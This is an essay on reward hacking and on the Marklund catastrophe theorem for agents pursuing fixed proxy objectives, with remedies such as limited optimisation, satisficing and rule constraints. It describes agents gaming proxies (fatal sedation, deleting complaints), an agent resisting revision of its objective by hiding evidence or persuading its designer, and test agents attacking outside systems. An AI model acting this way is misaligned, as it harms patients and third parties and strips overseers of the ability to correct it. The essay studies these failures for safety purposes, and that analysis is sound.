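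A wrong target is a problem even when the measure is perfect and nobody tampers with it. If the hospital tells an assistant to minimise pain, the assistant could do that by killing both patients painlessly, and measuring pain more accurately would not prevent this.

Roff sees reward hacking as an old problem for utilitarianism. Bentham held that pushpin, a simple game, is as good as poetry if it gives as much pleasure. If a father plays pushpin all day and neglects his children, we object because we think he should pursue something else. Roff argues that a reward hack likewise looks wrong only when we compare it with a goal that the reward leaves out. This explains wrong targets well, but it fits tampering less well, because deleting Ben's complaints doesn't serve even a hedonist's goal.

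### The model behind the catastrophe theorem

Most known cases of reward hacking are harmless, and designers can usually fix them by changing the reward. But Marklund and colleagues argue that an agent pursuing a fixed consequentialist objective tends to cause a catastrophe once it is capable enough.

The rewards they study score only outcomes, but in their model an outcome can be any series of future observations, including test results. Outcomes therefore cover more than what happens to the people affected.

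The designer's true reward, *r*\*, gives every outcome a number between −1 and 1. It is too complex to write down, so the designer gives the agent a proxy, *r̂*. The agent learns how likely each outcome *o* is under each policy π, which we write as ρ\*(*o* | π). It then chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward:

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{o} \rho^*(o \mid \pi)\,\hat{r}(o)$$

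The value of this policy, *V̂*, is the average true reward that it earns.

The mutual information between the two rewards, written *I*(*r*\*; *r̂*), is the number of bits the proxy carries about the true reward. A designer who sends the agent a message with a fixed length of *k* bits can convey at most *k* bits about the true reward. For example, if she answers 1,000 questions about which of two outcomes is better, her answers convey at most 1,000 bits.

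To define a catastrophe, Marklund and colleagues compare two kinds of ignorance:

- The contemporary value, *V*₀, is the best average true reward from a policy that contains no information about the environment or the designer's preferences. An untrained humanoid robot will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. For the power grid, *V*₀ is the value of running it as people do now.
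- The primordial value, *V̄*, is the best average true reward from an agent that knows its environment but maximises a reward containing no information about the designer's preferences. A superintelligent robot might rearrange the whole world to produce camera images that a random network happened to score highly.

They assume that *V̄* is close to zero and *V*₀ is much higher. They place a safety threshold, *V*†, between *V̄* + σ̄/2 and *V*₀, where σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximises the uninformative reward. Any performance below *V*† counts as a catastrophe, so if *V*† is just below *V*₀, even a modest decline from *V*₀ counts as one.

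### Why a safe proxy needs so much information

A simplified case shows how the theorem works. Every outcome is either safe, with a true reward of 1, or unsafe, with a true reward of 0. Suppose that 1% of outcomes are safe and that only 1% are attainable in the environment, but the designer doesn't know which ones are attainable.

We can imagine sorting the outcomes at random into 100 groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. The agent will choose the outcome in that group with the highest proxy reward. Since the designer doesn't know which group it will be, she needs a proxy that ranks a safe outcome first in many of the groups. In any given group, a proxy that carries no information has only a 1% chance of ranking a safe outcome first. Raising that chance to 50% takes at least 2.33 bits per group, or 233 bits in all.

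In the same case, a random policy may still be quite safe. Marklund and colleagues assume that a larger share of policies than of outcomes is safe. For example, 90% of policies might be harmless even if 99% of outcomes are harmful. The danger comes from an agent that is good at reaching the outcomes that score highest on its proxy.

The general theorem states that if the agent avoids a catastrophe, so that *V̂* is at least *V*†, then:

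$$I(r^*;\hat{r}) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\; d\!\left(V^{\dagger} \,\middle\|\, \bar{V} + \bar{\sigma}/2\right)$$

To find *p*_att, we take each outcome and ask how likely an agent that knew the environment would be to bring it about, averaged over the environments it might face. The highest such probability is *p*_att. The function *d* measures how far apart two probabilities are:

$$d(p \,\|\, q) = p\log_2\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

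If *V*† is 0.5 and *V̄* + σ̄/2 is 0.01, *d* is again 2.33. If the most attainable outcome has a one-in-a-billion chance, the designer must supply at least 2.33 billion bits, which would take more than two billion answers about pairs of outcomes.

Marklund and colleagues suggest a far larger figure for a coding agent. Describing one series of future prompts, data and logs might take terabytes, and the designer would need a contingency plan covering millions or billions of such series. But by their own analysis, the information needed depends on how many bits it takes to identify some safe outcome, which can be far fewer than it takes to describe one in full. If one outcome in a million is safe, about 20 bits are enough. The larger estimate holds only if safe outcomes are almost unimaginably rare. They may be, since most possible series of observations are noise, but nobody has measured this.

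### Which assumptions carry the conclusion

The theorem depends on four conditions:

- The designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment and never revises it.
- The agent knows the environment and finds the exact best policy for its proxy.
- The designer's preferences contain no information about which outcomes are attainable.
- The true reward of each outcome is independent of all the others, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about similar ones.

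Human preferences plainly don't meet the last condition. If Ben likes a quiet morning on Monday, he will probably like one on Tuesday. A hedonist would go further and say that the true reward depends only on pleasure and pain. That theory fits in one sentence, but a proxy based on it would still need a lot of information to recognise pleasure in any series of observations.

A second theorem relaxes this condition by sorting the outcomes into known groups in which every outcome has the same true reward. The bound then depends on how attainable a whole group is. An assistant couldn't bring about one exact minute-by-minute version of Ben's day, but it might have a 50% chance of giving him some comfortable day. With the other figures unchanged, the bound would fall from billions of bits to fewer than five.

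Marklund and colleagues reply that similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same circumstances. If a drug is out of stock, for example, no version of a comfortable day that requires it is attainable. When the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable, grouping them doesn't change the bound. But a comfortable day doesn't depend on one drug, and an assistant that can't produce one version may be able to produce another. The claim that safety needs an astronomical amount of information therefore depends heavily on the assumption that similar outcomes are attainable in the same circumstances.

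The second theorem also assumes that the groups are known exactly, which makes the designer's task look easier than it is. A ward where every patient is asleep may produce the same observations as a ward where every patient is dying. If the proxy puts both in one group, an agent that searches hard enough may find the ward where every patient is dying.

### Why limited optimisation can help

A third theorem shows that an imperfect proxy can be useful if the agent doesn't optimise it too hard. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' Law. The agent starts with a probability *P*₀(π) of using each policy and adjusts it according to the policy's expected proxy reward, *f*(π):

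$$P(\pi) \propto P_0(\pi)\, e^{\lambda f(\pi)}$$

The number λ is the optimisation pressure. When λ is zero, the agent keeps its starting probabilities, and as λ rises, it shifts probability towards whatever scores highest on the proxy.

Suppose the assistant starts by choosing no sedation, light sedation and moderate sedation equally often, and the fatal dose once in 10,000 days.

| λ | Chance of moderate sedation | Chance of fatal dose | Average value to the patient |
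|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 0.01% | −1.0 |
| 1 | 94.6% | 0.57% | 2.3 |
| 3 | 29.1% | 70.9% | −70.0 |

The average day improves a lot under some optimisation pressure, then becomes much worse as the pressure increases. But the hospital should not accept a λ of 1 either, because although the average day is better at that setting, the assistant would give the fatal dose 57 times as often as before.

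Goldilocks' Law holds no matter how few bits the proxy carries, as long as some of the best uninformed policies may turn out better than others. It guarantees only that some proxy and some level of pressure will beat *V*₀. The improvement may be tiny, and the theorem doesn't show how to find the right level.

Developers already limit how hard an objective is optimised by keeping a language model close to its original version during reinforcement learning, or by stopping training early. An objective that penalises departures from the original model is no longer purely consequentialist, because the penalty applies whatever the outcome.

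### How far the theorem fits current systems

Current systems only partly meet the conditions. Developers revise their rewards between training runs, and Stenseke's results rule out a method that finds the best policy in every environment. Many models also stop learning before deployment. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that such a model isn't explicitly optimising a consequentialist objective, although it may behave as if it were. If Turner is right about how training works, the model may not be pursuing its reward at all.

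The theorem therefore doesn't show that today's systems will cause a catastrophe. It also doesn't specify the level of capability at which the danger begins, so a designer can't use it to show that a system is safe. In 2026, AI agents being tested attacked outside organisations' computer systems while pursuing a score, so an agent doesn't need to be a perfect optimiser to harm people unconnected to its task.

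Sceptics can still ask why failures like the hidden tomatoes would lead to humans losing control. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* describes the kind of misalignment this would take, in which an agent gives far too little weight to how bad it would be for people to lose power. A flawed proxy does not by itself show that an agent has this fault, or that it could gain enough power for the fault to matter.

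### Revising the objective

The theorem assumes a fixed proxy, so a natural remedy is to keep revising the proxy. Marklund and colleagues suggest that the designer could give feedback while watching the agent, and that the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn about the designer's preferences from the environment. The agent can remain consequentialist throughout, because each version of the objective can still score only outcomes.

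An agent will ask useful questions only if it treats its proxy as evidence about what the designer wants. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 90% chance that zero requests means a comfortable patient, worth 5, and a 10% chance that it means a dead one, worth −100. Zero requests then has an expected value of −5.5, so the assistant will prefer moderate sedation, worth 3, or ask a doctor. An assistant certain that zero requests was best would have no reason to ask.

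Revising the objective after the first failure is too late if that failure is irreversible. A hospital can prohibit a fatal dose after one death, but a grid operator may be unable to correct the objective after the first failure. Marklund and colleagues accept that a designer can fix any particular failure once someone has identified it, but they worry that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

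The agent may also interfere with attempts to revise its objective. An agent that maximises its present objective has a reason to prevent any change that would lead it to score worse by that objective. It could hide evidence that would prompt a revision, or persuade the designer that none is needed.

### Settling for good enough

Another remedy is satisficing, which means accepting any option that is good enough. Roff points out that this does not guarantee the best outcome when objectives conflict. She suggests satiation instead, in which the agent eventually has enough reward. The idea comes from the virtue of moderation, and she expects it to be hard to express mathematically.

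Neither idea by itself rules out the fatal dose. If three requests a day is good enough, moderate sedation and the fatal dose both qualify, and an assistant that chose between them at random would kill about half its patients. One simple model of satiation, which caps the proxy reward at −3, also gives both options the same reward.

A cap can even favour the fatal dose. Suppose moderate sedation leads to three requests on 90% of days and six on the rest. Its average reward is then −3.3, while the fatal dose always earns −3. The assistant gains nothing from exceeding the cap, but it can still raise its average reward by reaching the cap more reliably.

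It would be safer to choose among the good-enough options in the same proportions as the starting policy does. With the original figures, the assistant would then choose moderate sedation 99.97% of the time. This works because the starting policy rarely chose the fatal dose, so the method requires a starting policy that is already fairly safe.

A satisficing agent can still be consequentialist, since it can judge acts only by their outcomes and accept any outcome that is good enough. An agent that favours familiar actions departs from consequentialism, because it treats two acts differently even when their outcomes are equally good.

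### Rules that limit the means

A designer can also restrict how the agent pursues its objective. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) separates an agent's mission from the norms it must respect. In its example, a home-care robot has to remind someone to take medication, help them shower and make breakfast as quickly as possible. The fastest order may break social expectations, such as having breakfast after the shower and taking medication after breakfast except on fasting days.

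The method looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy a rule φ:

$$\max_{\pi \text{ satisfies } \varphi} V_{\pi}(s_0)$$

Here *s*₀ is the starting state. The rule constrains probabilities, for example by requiring that the robot have at least an 85% chance of reaching its goal without first entering a hazard. The algorithm starts with a policy that satisfies the rule. In each state, it discards actions that would make the chance of success too low, then switches to the best remaining action if that raises the expected reward. It stops when no single switch would raise the expected reward.

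Makarova and Abbas prove that the final policy satisfies the rule and that no single permitted change of action would improve it, but a different combination of actions may still do better. On a map with six states and the 85% rule, the algorithm stopped at a suboptimal policy of this kind. Adding random exploration helped, but the algorithm still found the best policy in at most 42 of 100 runs at any setting. The method also needs the probabilities of each action's outcomes, which a hospital would have to estimate.

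It is debatable whether this agent is still consequentialist. In Makarova and Abbas's logic, an agent ought to bring about whatever the actions with the highest expected value would bring about. A rule therefore represents a second reward that nobody has written down, and the agent maximises its mission only among the policies that maximise that reward. But Makarova and Abbas suspect that some rules cannot be represented by any reward added up step by step. Someone would then have to use the rules to define which histories are best, which is circular if the rules were supposed to follow from what is best.

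Whether a consequentialist objective can include a rule depends more on what the rule restricts than on why the designer adopted it. A limit on the chance of a patient's death concerns outcomes, so the objective can include it. A ban on entering a patient's room without permission concerns the action, even if the designer adopted it because it leads to good outcomes.

Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, moves further from consequentialism. Her example is a robot that delivers packages across a narrow bridge. The robot infers its obligations from facts, such as whether someone is standing on the bridge or has fallen into the water. A technique called shielding can enforce the obligation not to push anyone off, while reinforcement learning trains the robot to rescue people. If it can't reach a drowning person without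 pushing someone else off the bridge, it has to rank the two obligations, and it can learn how from a human judge's feedback.

A rule against doses above the moderate level would solve the hospital's original problem, because the proxy ranks the remaining three options correctly. But an assistant with access to other drugs might find another way to stop requests. A list of permitted treatments is safer than a list of forbidden ones because it excludes methods that nobody has thought of, though it also excludes any good treatment that isn't yet on the list.

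### Rules first, calculation second

The philosopher R. M. Hare proposed a version of utilitarianism with two levels of thinking. In his version, people follow simple rules in everyday life and calculate what would produce the most happiness when the rules give no answer. The rules are justified by the happiness they produce.

Bauer's two-level utilitarian machine applies this idea. It follows its rules whenever they are sufficient. If they aren't, and it has enough time and information, it uses a utility calculator to find the best action and can store the result as a new rule. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* reverses the order, so that a machine calculates first and falls back on rules when it runs out of time.

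Bauer's order protects better against reward hacking, because familiar cases never reach the calculator. But unfamiliar cases do, and the proxy is least reliable for them. If the hospital introduced a new sedative, the machine might have no rule for it, calculate that a fatal dose produces the fewest requests, and save that dose as a rule. The designer could avoid this by requiring a doctor to approve new rules.

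*Moral Challenges for Bauer's Project of a Two-level Utilitarian AMA* finds difficulties in the analogy between human and machine morality, both in this model and in a rival based on virtue. One difference is that people need rules partly because they lack the time to calculate, while a fast machine may have enough time. *Decision Procedures for Artificial Moral Agents* argues that how an agent should make moral decisions depends on its capacities, so some machines should use different procedures from ours. A machine that calculates quickly may need fewer rules to save time, but more rules to stop it exploiting flaws in its proxy.

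The two-level machine is consequentialist in the sense that utility justifies its rules and decides the cases they don't cover. In familiar cases it follows the rules without comparing outcomes, so an observer who saw only those cases might think it was a deontologist.

### Why a consequentialist might not build a maximiser

A designer who judges everything by outcomes can still have good reason not to let an agent break a rule whenever it expects a better result. Suppose the agent breaks a rule only when it predicts a gain of 2. It is right 95% of the time. In the other 5% of cases, it has found a flaw in its proxy, and breaking the rule causes a loss of 100. Breaking the rule changes the result by 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 100, or −3.1 on average, so the designer should forbid it unless the chance of error is below about 2%.

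Roff objects that rule-following utilitarians must go back to judging single acts when breaking a rule would do more good. But an agent may be unable to tell whether breaking the rule really would do more good or its proxy is wrong. If it can't, always following the rule can produce the best results overall, which partly answers the objection. A designer who makes the agent follow the rule for this reason is a consequentialist, whether or not the agent is.

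Rules that limit an agent to familiar or approved methods also make it less likely to find a cure for cancer. Marklund and colleagues think the promise of superintelligence depends on rewarding outcomes like this, which people don't know how to achieve. A consequentialist designer would have to weigh the treatments lost against the disasters prevented, and loosen the rules if there were good evidence that the proxy had become more reliable.
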